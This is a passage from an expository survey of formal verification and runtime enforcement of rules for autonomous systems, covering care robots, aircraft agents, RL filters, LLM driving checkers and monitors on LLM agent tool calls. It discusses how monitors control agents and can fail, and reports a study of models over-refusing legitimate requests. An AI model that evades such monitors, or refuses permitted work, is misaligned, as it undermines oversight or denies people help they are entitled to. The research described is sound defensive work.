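Each rule seems reasonable, but they can conflict. Suppose the user falls at 12:00 and doesn't want the robot to call anyone. The robot must not call before 12:04. If the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01, the robot must call by 12:03, so it can't obey both rules.

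Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which would let the robot call at 12:01. This removes the conflict, but it also lets the robot call against the user's wishes after one minute, even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would have been better.

The rule about falls also fails when the person is unconscious, because she can't agree to anything. The robot would treat her silence as a refusal and not call for help. The researchers correct this by applying the ban only if the person is responsive. The robot must then be able to tell whether she is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether she answers. But when the researchers later describe how the robot would enforce the corrected rule, they write that it blocks the call unless the person agrees. Taken literally, this would bring back the original mistake, so a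 reviewer should also check the rules in the finished software.

Two kinds of tool can find such problems automatically. Sinem Getir Yaman and colleagues translate the rules into a formal language for timed processes and use a model checker to compare them in pairs. The other kind of tool translates the entire set of rules into logic and searches for a sequence of events that would reveal a problem. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) applies this approach to nine real-world case studies. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), by Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, describes a tool that uses it to make five checks. The examples below apply these checks to care robots.

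| Problem | What the tool looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | A rule that nobody can ever obey once it applies | One rule requires a call after every smoke alarm, and another forbids all calls |
| Situational conflict | A situation in which obeying one rule breaks another | The fall followed by the smoke alarm |
| Redundancy | A rule that adds nothing to the others | A five-minute deadline for a call that must already happen within two |
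| Restrictiveness | Rules that prevent something the system must be able to do | No call for an unconscious person |
| Insufficiency | Rules that allow something harmful | Opening the curtains while the user is undressed, if nobody wrote the exception |

To check for insufficiency, for instance, the tool searches for a sequence of events in which the robot obeys every rule and the harm still occurs. If it finds one, it shows the sequence to the stakeholders. The last two checks work only for goals and harms that somebody has written down.

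In a trial by Kolyakov and colleagues, eight professionals, including a lawyer, a doctor, an ethicist and two engineers, wrote 233 rules. The researchers and participants then used an early version of the tool to find 40 problems in the rules. This is good evidence that experts make mistakes writing such rules, and that sign-off alone would miss some of them. The trial doesn't show how many problems remained. In a later trial, four people took less time to understand and fix problems when they used an improved version, though four is too few to say how much the improvement would help other groups.

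### What the rules leave out

Once the stakeholders have agreed on a set of rules, much of the ethical question becomes an ordinary verification problem. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a robot designed to finish fetching ingredients before it responds to a fall. A model checker found a sequence in which five minutes pass before the robot calls for help, one minute more than the rule allows. The engineers can correct the design without discussing moral philosophy, and a regulator can read the rule that it broke.

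The disadvantage is that the robot can't work out a good exception that nobody wrote. Suppose the dressing robot's user calmly asks it to open the curtains because she wants to signal to a neighbour for help. She is undressed but not highly distressed, so the robot explains that it can't open them. A human carer would open them immediately. An agent that ranked a person's safety above her privacy might do the same, if it understood why she was asking.

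Townsend and colleagues accept that no list of exceptions will be complete. They recommend stopping when more changes would not increase anyone's confidence in the rule. This is practical, but a group may become confident only because it has run out of ideas.

New information can also make good rules unworkable. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that monitors a patient's vital signs outdoors. If the patient withdraws consent to some of the tracking during monitoring, one rule requires the system to stop and another requires it to continue, so the controller gets stuck. A tool found this conflict before deployment because the developers had included changes of consent in their model.

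SLEEC rules also cover only part of what a system does. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that they govern how a system responds to particular conditions, not its overall goals. A robot could follow every rule about curtains and falls while pursuing an unethical goal. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which gives the rules a precise logical form, likewise says that an ethical review of the entire system is still essential.

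### Should machines reason about ethics at all?

The smart home also supports a more basic objection to explicit machine ethics, which is that many machines don't need it. A smoke alarm wired to the lights and a siren would have evacuated the house. The ethical reasoner added another way for the system to fail and had no benefit in this case. Developers can also remove the capability that creates an ethical problem. For example, an infrared motion sensor raises fewer privacy concerns than a camera-based one, and it doesn't need to reason about privacy.

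Dennis and Fisher reply that designers increasingly can't determine in advance how ethical each action will be, because systems now work in changing and uncertain surroundings. This is a good reason to use explicit ethics when an aircraft has to choose between unexpected landing sites, but a weak one when a designer can list the situations the system will face. It would make sense to require developers to show that simpler rules, or a less capable machine, would not be adequate.

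Another objection is that an ethical machine is easy to turn into an unethical one. Reversing an agent's ranking of harms is enough to make it seek them out. The misprinted ranks in the brake-failure example would have sent an unmanned aircraft towards a manned one, and an attacker could make the same change deliberately. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their method for changing an agent's ethics according to context could also produce unethical behaviour.

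They reply that clear, readable policies make it harder for anyone to develop and deploy such a system openly. Charisi and colleagues similarly want regulators to be able to read a robot's ethical code, and want developers to protect that code from hackers. These measures help only if somebody checks the version that is running. An attacker can also tamper with software that has no explicit policy by changing an ordinary threshold, and that change may be harder to notice.

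People can also exploit a well-designed policy without changing the code. Charisi and colleagues imagine children learning that driverless cars slow down near them and making a game of it. The delays annoy passengers, and eventually somebody disables the safeguard. Developers would have to consider how people will respond to the car's behaviour as well as whether that behaviour is good.

Another worry is that developers will settle old philosophical disputes simply by choosing a theory to program. Charisi and colleagues point out that learning ethics from examples doesn't avoid this, because someone still has to choose which features of a situation the system uses. If the data describe only the consequences of actions, for example, the system can't learn that motives matter. SLEEC rules don't require choosing a single theory, but their writers still have to decide which principle matters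 more in each case.

### Who may set the policy

Checking a policy thoroughly won't make people agree with it. Townsend and colleagues observe that if people disagree about a moral question and have a machine answer it, they will then disagree about whether the machine's answer is legitimate. A certifying body can't settle the moral question, so it needs to know who had the authority to decide.

Charisi and colleagues suggest that regulators could set general requirements, designers could add stricter ones, and users could choose their own preferences within those limits. This division is sensible, but it doesn't specify which decisions each group should make. They cite a poll on whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink, in which people's answers depended on who owned the robot. An alcoholic who bought the robot has a stronger claim to be obeyed than one using a hospital's robot.

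One reasonable test for who should set an ethical requirement is who will bear the consequences. A resident should usually decide whether her curtains are open, because the loss of privacy is hers, but she shouldn't be able to stop the house from evacuating her children or her guests. A legislature should make decisions that put strangers at risk, such as how a car distributes danger in traffic, and Germany's parliament has already made some of them.

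Model checking can help enforce this division. A regulator could require the evacuation property to hold under every setting that users are allowed to choose. Residents could then change their preferences about electricity or screen time, and the software would reject any combination that broke the public requirement.

Consultation is a weaker source of authority than law. Townsend and colleagues argue that involving stakeholders makes the rules more legitimate, even if some disagreements remain. But developers usually decide whom to invite. Dennis and colleagues ask who is excluded from such consultations. Their question applies to the trial that produced 233 rules, because its participants took part as professionals rather than as people who would live with the robots. The developers of the care robot chose its tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.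 But some users may be unable to explain what they want, and a carer's preferences may differ from theirs.

Charisi and colleagues also warn of "cultural imperialism", in which a system carries the ethics of the society that built it into the society that uses it. A company could let buyers adjust the policy, but it would then have to decide which local customs to accept. Some customs may harm people who had no part in making them, such as a woman whose relatives want the robot to report where she goes.

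If the stakeholders can't agree on the requirements, Calinescu and colleagues consider cancelling the system a positive outcome, because it keeps a machine that might violate people's norms out of use. This is a reasonable default for a new product, but cancelling can also harm people. Without the care robot, a person who falls at home alone may lie on the floor for hours, and whoever cancels the project accepts that risk on her behalf.

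## From a proved decision-maker to a working system

The proofs about aircraft, cars and ethical agents all carry the same condition, which is that the agent does the right thing *to the best of its beliefs*. Suppose a developer proves that a car's agent satisfies

□(B at_stop_sign → D stop)

In words, whenever the agent believes that it has reached a stop sign, it stops. Suppose the car's camera misses one stop sign in 10,000. When that happens, the agent never forms the belief, so the car runs the sign without violating the formula, and the proof still holds. A car that passes ten stop signs a day would run one about every three years, but a fleet of 10,000 such cars would run ten a day.

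The developer has to close three gaps:

- between beliefs and the world, because the camera may miss the sign;
- between the model and the code, because the software in the car may differ from what the model checker examined;
- between the command and the motion, because the car may slide past the line after its software has applied the brakes.

### Checking what the agent believes

To be 95% confident that the camera misses fewer than one sign in 10,000, a developer would have to test it on about 30,000 signs without a single miss. Even then, the result would apply only to signs and weather like those in the test.

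A second camera may help less than expected, because a branch or a low sun can hide a sign from both cameras. If each camera misses one sign in 10,000 and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same sign once in 100 million. If one miss in ten has a shared cause, both will miss at least one sign in 100,000, which is a thousand times as many.

Manas and colleagues describe how an attacker can make a neural network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by slightly changing the image. One remedy is to build rules about the shape and colour of signs into the network's training. Networks trained this way did much better under attack and about as well on ordinary images.

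Another method, *conformal prediction*, returns a set of possible labels that contains the correct one with a chosen frequency, such as 99.99%. The agent could then stop whenever "stop sign" is in the set, though this would cause some unnecessary stops. Manas and colleagues report that comparing related judgements, such as what an object is and where it is, can make these sets up to 80% smaller without losing the guarantee. However, the guarantee holds only on average, so a system could reach 99.99% overall and do much worse at night.

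### Comparing the model with a simulator

AJPF narrows the gap between model and code by running the agent's own program, but the agent's surroundings are still a model. In the 2011 aircraft study, that model consisted only of messages, so AJPF could not check any rule that specifies a distance.

A year later, Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, combined model checking with flight simulation to check one rule, which forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. This is a low-flying rule. The rule about other aircraft only forbids flying so close as to create a danger of collision, and the researchers assumed that 500 feet was a safe distance from other aircraft too.

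In their scenario, another aircraft flies head-on towards the unmanned one and never changes course. When it comes within 20,000 feet, a sensor alerts the agent, which turns right. The agent returns to its route once the other aircraft is out of range. The study had five steps:

1. The researchers flew the scenario in a simulator with detailed flight dynamics and recorded the manoeuvre.
2. They built a simpler model of both aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, which AJPF could run together with the agent's collision-avoidance plans.
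3. AJPF checked that the agent never believes the separation is less than 500 feet. In the model, this belief is always accurate.
4. They repeated the check for sensor ranges from 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre.
5. They compared the model's results with the simulator's.

The property held at every range. But with the sensor range set to 20,000 feet, the aircraft came within 1,129 feet of each other in the model and 820 feet in the simulator. The distances differed partly because the aircraft in the model changed heading instantly, while the one in the simulator turned at 0.83 degrees a second. When the researchers added this turn rate to the model, the closest distance fell to 929 feet, and the property still held.

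The model's figures were too high both before and after the correction. This did no harm because every figure was well above the 500 feet the rule required. But if the rule had required 1,000 feet, the original model would have passed at the full sensor range while the simulated aircraft would have broken it. The simulator is also a model, and only flight tests can show how accurate it is.

The results also suggest a minimum detection range that a regulator can test a sensor against. In the original model, the smallest separation was about 5.6% of the sensor's range (944 feet at 16,700 feet, and 1,129 feet at 20,000 feet). If this proportion holds at shorter ranges, an aircraft that detects the other one less than about 8,900 feet away will break the 500-foot limit. An aircraft that turns gradually would need more warning.

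Adding detail to a model can make it cover fewer situations. The model with positions covers one head-on encounter at a time, whereas in the model with messages any alert can arrive at any moment. The researchers suggest using several models with different amounts of detail.

Model checking can also find faults that simulation misses. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues checked a fuller version of the agent against 23 properties taken from the Rules of the Air and from interviews with experts. One property required the agent to eventually delete every fuel reading. AJPF found a violation, which the researchers traced to a missing instruction. The agent took readings at three points in a flight but deleted them at only two. With two different fuel levels in its memory, it could have approved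 a route without having enough fuel. The simulations never exposed the fault because the aircraft always had enough fuel in them.

The study covered somewhat less than the number of properties suggests. Three rules about avoiding other aircraft share a single formula: if the agent believes another aircraft is on a collision course, it eventually switches to emergency avoidance. Whether the aircraft then turns right depends on its route planner, which the researchers assumed would work correctly.

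### Checking while the system runs

Checks before deployment can't anticipate everything an agent will encounter, especially if it learns or works with agents that come and go. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, therefore proposes that agents also check themselves during operation. In her design, a runtime monitor can specify the events that trigger a check, the property that must hold, and a repair to make if it doesn't. For the car, these could be:

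- Trigger: the car comes within 50 metres of a junction where its map shows a stop sign.
- Property: within one second, the agent believes there is a stop sign ahead.
- Repair: the car slows down and prepares to stop.

Because the map is a separate source of information, this monitor can catch a sign that the camera missed. If the monitor relied on the camera too, it would miss the same signs as the agent.

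Costantini lets the designer choose what to monitor and how often, because the agent has to pause its other work for each check. A repair can replace part of the agent's software. The developer's proof might then no longer apply to the running program, so a regulator should ask for each possible replacement to be verified in advance.

A monitor may detect a violation too late to prevent it. *Online verification* checks a manoeuvre before the vehicle starts it. *SanDRA* cites work on this by Althoff and Dolan in 2014 and by Pek and colleagues in 2020, who used it to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents. The method computes every position another driver could reach, instead of predicting what she will probably do. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s². After one second it will be between 16 and 24 metres further on, and after two seconds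 between 24 and 56 metres. The range of possible positions grows from 8 to 32 metres, so the method is practical only for looking a few seconds ahead.

The procedure, a form of *reachability analysis*, is as follows:

1. Compute all the space that other road users could occupy at each moment.
2. Compute the positions and speeds that the vehicle itself could reach while keeping out of that space and obeying the rules.
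3. If none remain at some moment, reject the manoeuvre.
4. Always keep a fail-safe plan that brings the vehicle to a state where it can stay safely, such as a standstill. Use it if no manoeuvre passes.

The guarantee is that the car won't cause a collision. It holds only if the sensors detect the other road users and those road users stay within the assumed limits. A speeding driver could still hit the car from behind.

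There is also a technical weakness, because computing exactly which states a vehicle can reach is generally infeasible and researchers compute a slightly larger set instead. This is cautious for other vehicles, since it keeps more space clear than necessary, but not for the autonomous vehicle itself, whose set may include states it can't reach. An empty set therefore proves that a manoeuvre is impossible, but a non-empty set doesn't prove that it is possible, so the planner still has to find a path that the vehicle can drive.

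### Filtering a learned controller

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries many actions, receives rewards or penalties, and learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward. If the program is a neural network, it has no readable plans to verify. Developers can penalise illegal actions during training, which makes them rarer but doesn't rule them out. A filter removes the illegal actions, and the network chooses from the rest.

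Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, built a filter for a ship that must obey the COLREGS:

| Situation | Actions the filter allows |
|---|---|
| No collision course | All |
| The ship must hold its course | Keeping its course and speed |
| The ship must give way | Turns that avoid a collision and are large enough for the other vessel to notice |
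| A collision could be imminent | The emergency controller's manoeuvre |

The filter detects an emergency by computing everywhere the other vessel could go and checking whether the ship would enter that area by continuing straight ahead. The emergency controller usually steers behind the other vessel. When the two vessels are nearly head-on, that would increase the danger, so the ship first turns by 90 degrees.

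Krasowski and Althoff proved that the filter switches between these situations as their formulas require. In simulations, the filtered ship always obeyed the formalised rules, never collided, and usually reached its goal. Trained ships without the filter often broke the rules and collided, even when their training rewards were based on the rules.

The evidence that the system avoids collisions is weaker than the evidence that it follows the rules. The COLREGS don't specify how a ship should minimise risk in an emergency, so the researchers could not verify that their emergency controller does so. They observed no collisions, but they didn't prove that none could occur. They also assumed only two vessels, no fixed obstacles and no measurement errors, so the filter doesn't ensure that the system's beliefs match the world.

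In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues wrote their rules in defeasible deontic logic instead. Their filter, the supervisor, receives a list of possible moves, works out which ones the norms forbid, and passes the others to the trained agent. A developer can change the norms without retraining the agent, and a log records how the supervisor applied them. The researchers tested the supervisor on a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which eating ghosts earns points but a norm forbids it. In a "vegetarian" version, where Pac-Man may eat only one of the two ghosts, they achieved full compliance by adding norms they had identified from the log.

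A supervisor that filters actions by checking only one move ahead can lead an agent into a dead end. For example, Pac-Man could enter a corridor and end up directly between two ghosts he is forbidden to eat. The supervisor would then have to forbid every action, because any move might result in eating a ghost, and so might standing still if a ghost moved into his square.

### A language model behind a checker

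*SanDRA* applies online verification to driving decisions made by a language model, which also has no readable plans. It works as follows:

1. A program describes the road, the car and the surrounding traffic in words.
2. The language model ranks three decisions. Each combines a choice of speed (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a choice of lane.
3. A checker translates each decision into temporal logic and adds three German traffic rules: keep a safe distance, don't brake abruptly without a reason, and obey the speed limit.
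4. The car carries out the highest-ranked decision that passes. If none does, it follows a fail-safe plan.

The researchers mostly used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of its three decisions was safe about 99.8% of the time. The researchers left the traffic rules out of this test because many of the human drivers in the recordings had broken them.

The researchers also ran *SanDRA* in a motorway simulator and compared it with DiLu, an earlier driving system that uses a language model without formal verification. Some versions of *SanDRA* assumed that other cars would do the most likely thing, while others accounted for everything those cars could do. The results below are for heavy traffic on four lanes, with 30 runs of 30 steps for each version.

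| Version | Runs without a collision | Average steps with no collision or broken rule | Steps using the fail-safe plan | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 | – | 94.8 m |
| *SanDRA*, likeliest behaviour, no rules | 73.3% | 10.9 | 6.8% | 93.7 m |
| *SanDRA*, likeliest behaviour, with rules | 96.7% | 19.9 | 25.0% | 68.4 m |
| *SanDRA*, all possible behaviour, no rules | 100% | 14.1 | 7.4% | 88.6 m |
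| *SanDRA*, all possible behaviour, with rules | 100% | 20.9 | 26.9% | 70.1 m |

The versions that allowed for all possible behaviour also had no collisions in two other traffic settings. The versions that relied on the most likely behaviour were less safe. In lighter traffic, the one without rules completed 25 of its 30 runs, compared with 28 for DiLu. That difference could be due to chance, but the five collisions show that a checker can approve a dangerous decision if its prediction is wrong.

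The results for obeying the law were much weaker. Even the best version avoided both collisions and violations in only about 21 of 30 steps. One reason is that the car usually started too close to the vehicle ahead and had to brake hard to restore the distance. Adding the rules to the checker also made the car use its fail-safe plan much more often and cover about 20% less distance.

In another example, the car approaches a junction too fast behind another vehicle. It can't restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, so no proposed decision satisfies both rules, and the car makes a fail-safe stop. In the formula for the braking rule, a fail-safe stop counts as a good reason to brake, so the researchers had in effect already decided which rule to relax.

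The checker took an average of 0.033 seconds. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer, during which a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 167 metres, and a smaller model running locally took 0.67 seconds. Checking all 12 combinations of speed and lane was also faster than waiting for a language model, so the car can find the safe decisions without one and needs it only to choose between them.

### When every action breaks a rule

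If a filter removes every action, the system must stop, relax a rule or rank the violations.

*SanDRA* stops the car and leaves relaxing the rules outside its scope. Stopping is a reasonable default at a junction, much like Germany's minimal-risk condition, but it is more dangerous in a motorway lane.

Krasowski and Althoff relax the less important rules. Their emergency rule takes priority over the others, so a ship that would otherwise have to hold its course may turn to avoid a collision, as Rule 2 of the COLREGS allows.

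Neufeld and colleagues rank the violations. If no permitted action is left, their supervisor chooses the "lesser evil" by giving each action a score:

score = number of norms obeyed − number of norms violated

This scoring treats all norms as equally important. Suppose one action obeys two minor norms but violates the norm against hitting people, for a score of 1. Another avoids hitting people but violates both minor norms, for a score of −1. The supervisor would choose the first action and hit someone. A strict ranking like Ethan's would prevent this.

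An agent may also have new duties after it breaks a rule. For example, a driver who hits a parked car must stop and leave her details. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) train agents to minimise the penalties for violations, and their case studies include duties of this kind. Training can teach an agent what to do after a violation, but it doesn't guarantee any particular decision, whereas a filter can.

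The three filters support different claims:

| Filter | If no action is legal | What its developer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| *SanDRA* | Follows a fail-safe plan | The car won't cause a collision if its sensors are accurate and other road users stay within the assumed limits |
| Krasowski and Althoff | Uses the emergency controller | The ship obeys the formalised encounter rules when it meets one other vessel; its emergency manoeuvres are unverified |
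| Neufeld and colleagues | Chooses the highest score | The agent never takes a forbidden action when the supervisor finds a permitted one |

To make a claim about a whole system, a developer has to add up the ways it can fail. Suppose that, for every million stop signs, the camera misses 100, a software fault loses the command to stop once, and the brakes or the road surface prevent the car from stopping in time 10 times. The car will then run at most 111 signs in a million. The agent's decisions add nothing to this total because the developer has proved them correct, so a better proof can't reduce it. Adding a monitor that uses a map could reduce the number of signs the car runs because of the camera. If the map shows 99% of the signs that the camera misses, and the car always stops when the monitor warns it, that number falls from 100 to 1 and the total from 111 to 12. Most of the remaining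 failures would then come from the brakes and the road surface.

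## Software agents built on language models

A software agent built on a language model can take on almost any task that people do at a computer, whereas a car, a ship or a care robot has a fixed job, and its developer can list most of the rules that apply to it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes the agent's work as a loop that starts with an instruction in ordinary words. The language model plans an action, the agent carries it out, and the model receives the result before planning the next one. Most of these actions are *tool calls*, which are requests to other software, such as a browser, an email account or a payment service.

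A software agent built on a language model is much harder to certify than the unmanned aircraft that Webster and colleagues verified, which had 44 plans and a short list of things it could perceive. A user may ask the agent to book a holiday and then prepare a tax return, so nobody can list all the situations it will encounter. German law restricts driverless cars to approved areas. The nearest equivalent for a software agent is to limit its tools, but a web browser alone gives it access to millions of other people's systems, which change without notice.

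The relevant law is also much broader than a highway code. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that an agent building a website should respect copyright, and one marketing a product should not make fraudulent claims. A system used in medical diagnosis would have to meet professional standards of care and follow rules on informed consent.

Finally, the decision process is learned. A model checker could explore every combination of the aircraft's perceptions, but it could not explore every text a language model might receive. A page of 500 words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take 50,000⁵⁰⁰ forms, a number with about 2,350 digits. Most of these pages would be gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too many for any tool to search. Like other neural networks, the model has no readable plans to check instead. It can write an explanation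 of its action, but the explanation may not match the computation that produced the action.

### An agent with legal duties

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing agents to obey the law in general instead of programming them with particular rules. Their proposal concerns future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. A law-following agent is loyal to its user, but it refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that serves its user and the risk seems worth taking.

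The proposal does not translate statutes into formulas, because language models can already read statutes and court decisions. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while its later model o3 earned several A+ grades. These exams test whether a model can reason about the law, but they don't show whether an agent will obey it while pursuing a goal. A regulator also has no formula to examine, because the model interprets the law internally, case by case.

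O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect an agent to obey every law. They consider the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of compensation for harm) much more important than niche rules, but don't settle the full list. They think the case for requiring obedience to the law is strongest for agents that exercise government power, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits, and an agent won't refuse an unlawful order out of fear of prison or disgrace.

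A program is not a legal person, so it may seem odd to give it duties. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that rights and duties can be separated. The law already protects people in a coma without expecting them to perform duties, and it could do the reverse for agents. They define a *legal actor* by two conditions:

- the law treats the entity's actions as its own;
- the law imposes duties on it.

A legal actor need not have rights. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the agent to a knife that could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade. It would be reasonable to require such a knife to retract its blade. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looks for existing legal analogues of such an actor and finds one in Spain.

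Many offences require a mental state, such as intent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest treating an intention as a disposition to take actions that further a goal and avoid those that frustrate it. Under this definition, a court could assess an agent's intentions from its behaviour without deciding whether it is conscious.

### When the agent should refuse

An agent should refuse if it concludes that an action would break a law it must follow. When the law is unclear, an agent that relies on its own reading may act on a very unorthodox one. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, since courts have the authority to settle such questions. The prediction would need limits so that the agent does not conclude that an action is lawful because it could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or obtain a pardon. Prediction also helps little with rules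 that bind the government but rarely come before a court.

Someone must also decide how much legal risk an agent may take. O'Keefe and colleagues think an agent should sometimes be able to take an action that may be illegal, but they don't specify when. Such a limit would resemble Britain's "acceptably low risk" of traffic infractions, except that nobody has a record of how well people ordinarily follow the law in all areas to compare an agent with. An agent that declined every action with a 1% chance of being illegal could do little work involving copyright, where lawyers often disagree.

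O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a developer may also want an agent to follow ethical principles, but they argue that research should concentrate on the law whenever an agent needs limits beyond its user's wishes. They cite Google's Gemini as an example of relying on ethical principles instead. In 2024 it produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 after Google tried to make its images more varied, and many people objected to a company building its own values into a product. Democratically made laws have a better claim to acceptance than a company's values, come from recognised sources, and have courts to settle disputes about them.

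Developers currently write their own policies for how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's "constitution" and OpenAI's "model spec". Kolt and colleagues complain that the choice of principles in such documents is often opaque and lacks public input. They regard legal compliance as a minimum that other ethical requirements can supplement. This approach works when ethics requires more than the law, but not when it requires something the law forbids.

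### Unjust laws and needless refusals

The most obvious objection is that some laws are unjust. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the law is imperfect but has more legitimacy in a republic than any other single source of values. They also accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. Their reply is convincing for laws against fraud and violence, which few people want an agent to break. It is much less convincing under a dictatorship, because it depends on laws being democratic.

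Some apparent violations are lawful because the law includes necessity defences, such as the one in section 16 of Germany's Act on Regulatory Offences. An agent that follows the law should take these defences into account, because one that checks only the prohibitions will refuse too often.

Current models do seem to refuse too often. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. They used 1,290 invented requests for help with breaking a rule. A small group of rules were fair and deserved obedience. The others had one of these defects:

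- the authority had no right to make the rule;
- the content was unjust or absurd;
- the authority applied the rule unfairly, for example retroactively;
- the rule was sound, but the user had a good reason to break it.

The models refused 75.4% of the requests about defective rules or justified exceptions. In 57.5% of cases, they discussed the reason for not obeying the rule, but usually still did not help. In one scenario, a journalist under authoritarian censorship asked two chatbots for advice, and only one helped.

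The cases are limited evidence because a language model wrote them, another classified the answers, and people can disagree about which rules deserve obedience. Many of the rules came from landlords, employers and clubs rather than governments. An agent that reasoned well about law might refuse fewer of those requests, because a landlord's rule is sometimes illegal. The study also tested only chat answers. A model that refuses to advise on breaking a rule may still break one itself when it has tools and a task to finish, so the refusal rate doesn't measure how well an agent complies.

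Refusals can be dangerous as well as annoying. In the workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and leaves soldiers on its own side exposed. They also warn that an agent could learn to refuse unfairly. If its training data link men with violent crime, it may refuse a man's request that it would carry out for a woman.

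### Whose law, and how strictly

An agent developed in California may run on a server in Ireland, work for a user in Germany and affect somebody in Brazil. Kolt and colleagues list each of these locations as a possible basis for deciding which law applies. They suggest giving agents location data, up-to-date legal databases for each country and instructions on jurisdiction, then testing whether they choose correctly. This is a sensible way to find the relevant laws, but those laws may conflict. If one country's court orders the agent's user to disclose a file and another country's privacy law forbids it, the agent needs a ranking of the two, which both countries might reject.

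Another objection is that people have never lived under perfectly enforced laws. In the workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues discuss research on what would happen if software monitored every website for compliance with European data protection law. Rules that authorities seldom enforce could suddenly have much harsher effects than legislators intended. They answer that agents probably shouldn't obey every law perfectly, but someone must then decide how strictly agents should comply.

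Uniform obedience also gives judges unusual power. If one judge could change how every agent interprets a law, a single mistaken ruling would immediately affect them all. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

Some participants at the workshop worried that giving duties to agents would distract from the companies that build them. The original proposal tries to prevent this by requiring developers and users to ensure their agents follow the law. Other participants thought that an agent with duties would also need some rights, such as a right to appeal. The organisers accept this point, though they think agents could still have far fewer rights than people.

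### Checking each tool call

A developer who can't prove what a language model will decide can still control which decisions take effect. *AgentSpec* does this with a runtime monitor similar to Costantini's. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions, and an enforcement action. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that a user has asked to send $100 to Bob:

- Trigger: the agent is about to transfer money.
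- Condition: the recipient is not a verified family member.
- Enforcement: ask the user to approve the transfer.

The check works as follows:

1. The language model proposes a tool call.
2. Before the call takes effect, the monitor looks for rules with a matching trigger.
3. It evaluates each rule's conditions, which are short programs that return true or false. The rule applies only if they are all true.
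4. It carries out the enforcement action. It can stop the agent, ask the user, run a prepared action or tell the language model to reconsider.
5. If the call goes ahead, the agent observes the result and plans its next action, and the monitor checks that one too.

The monitor can also run checks when the agent's surroundings change or when the agent is about to finish its task. In the money example, a developer could try to prove:

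□(D transfer → family_recipient ∨ user_approved)

The property to prove is that whenever the agent transfers money, the recipient is a family member or the user has approved the transfer. The proof wouldn't need to cover the language model, because the monitor is an ordinary program outside it. The proof would depend on every transfer passing through the monitor and on the condition being accurate. If Bob is the user's son and a new employee is also called Bob, a condition that compares only names will allow a transfer to the employee without the user's approval.

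Prompting the language model to revise its action gives a weaker guarantee than stopping the agent. The model generates the correction, so a developer would have to check the new action too.

### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on three kinds of agent. They gave the first, which writes and runs programs, 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. It tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The researchers report over 90%, which matches these counts if one leaves out two categories in which the agent ran programs that did not contain the requested flaw, so there was nothing to flag. Of the 31 other programs the rules missed, 22 were in one category, side-channel vulnerabilities, in which a program leaks secrets indirectly.

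The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and allowed the 58 that were harmless, so about one warning in six was a false alarm. Careful researchers can identify these, but a busy user who sees many needless warnings may start approving everything.

The second agent controlled a household robot. It carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category, such as those that would break something, without the rules and none with them. One rule let it pour water only onto objects on an approved list, which allowed a houseplant but not a laptop. The rules reduced the share of safe tasks it completed only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

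The third was an automated driving system, tested in eight scenarios that had led to traffic violations or left the car stuck. With the rules, it passed every run. The checks added only milliseconds in these experiments.

These results show that the rules can express many useful restrictions. They are weaker evidence of how well the rules handle unforeseen dangers, because the researchers wrote the code agent's rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. In a separate experiment, OpenAI's o1, now an old model, wrote the rules. For the code and robot agents, the researchers gave it a tenth of the risky cases and tested its rules on the rest.

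| Agent | Rules written by people | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Flagged 333 of 422 programs | Caught 87.26% of risky code |
| Household robot | Prevented every hazardous task | 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall |
| Driving | Passed all eight scenarios | Prevented violations in five of eight |

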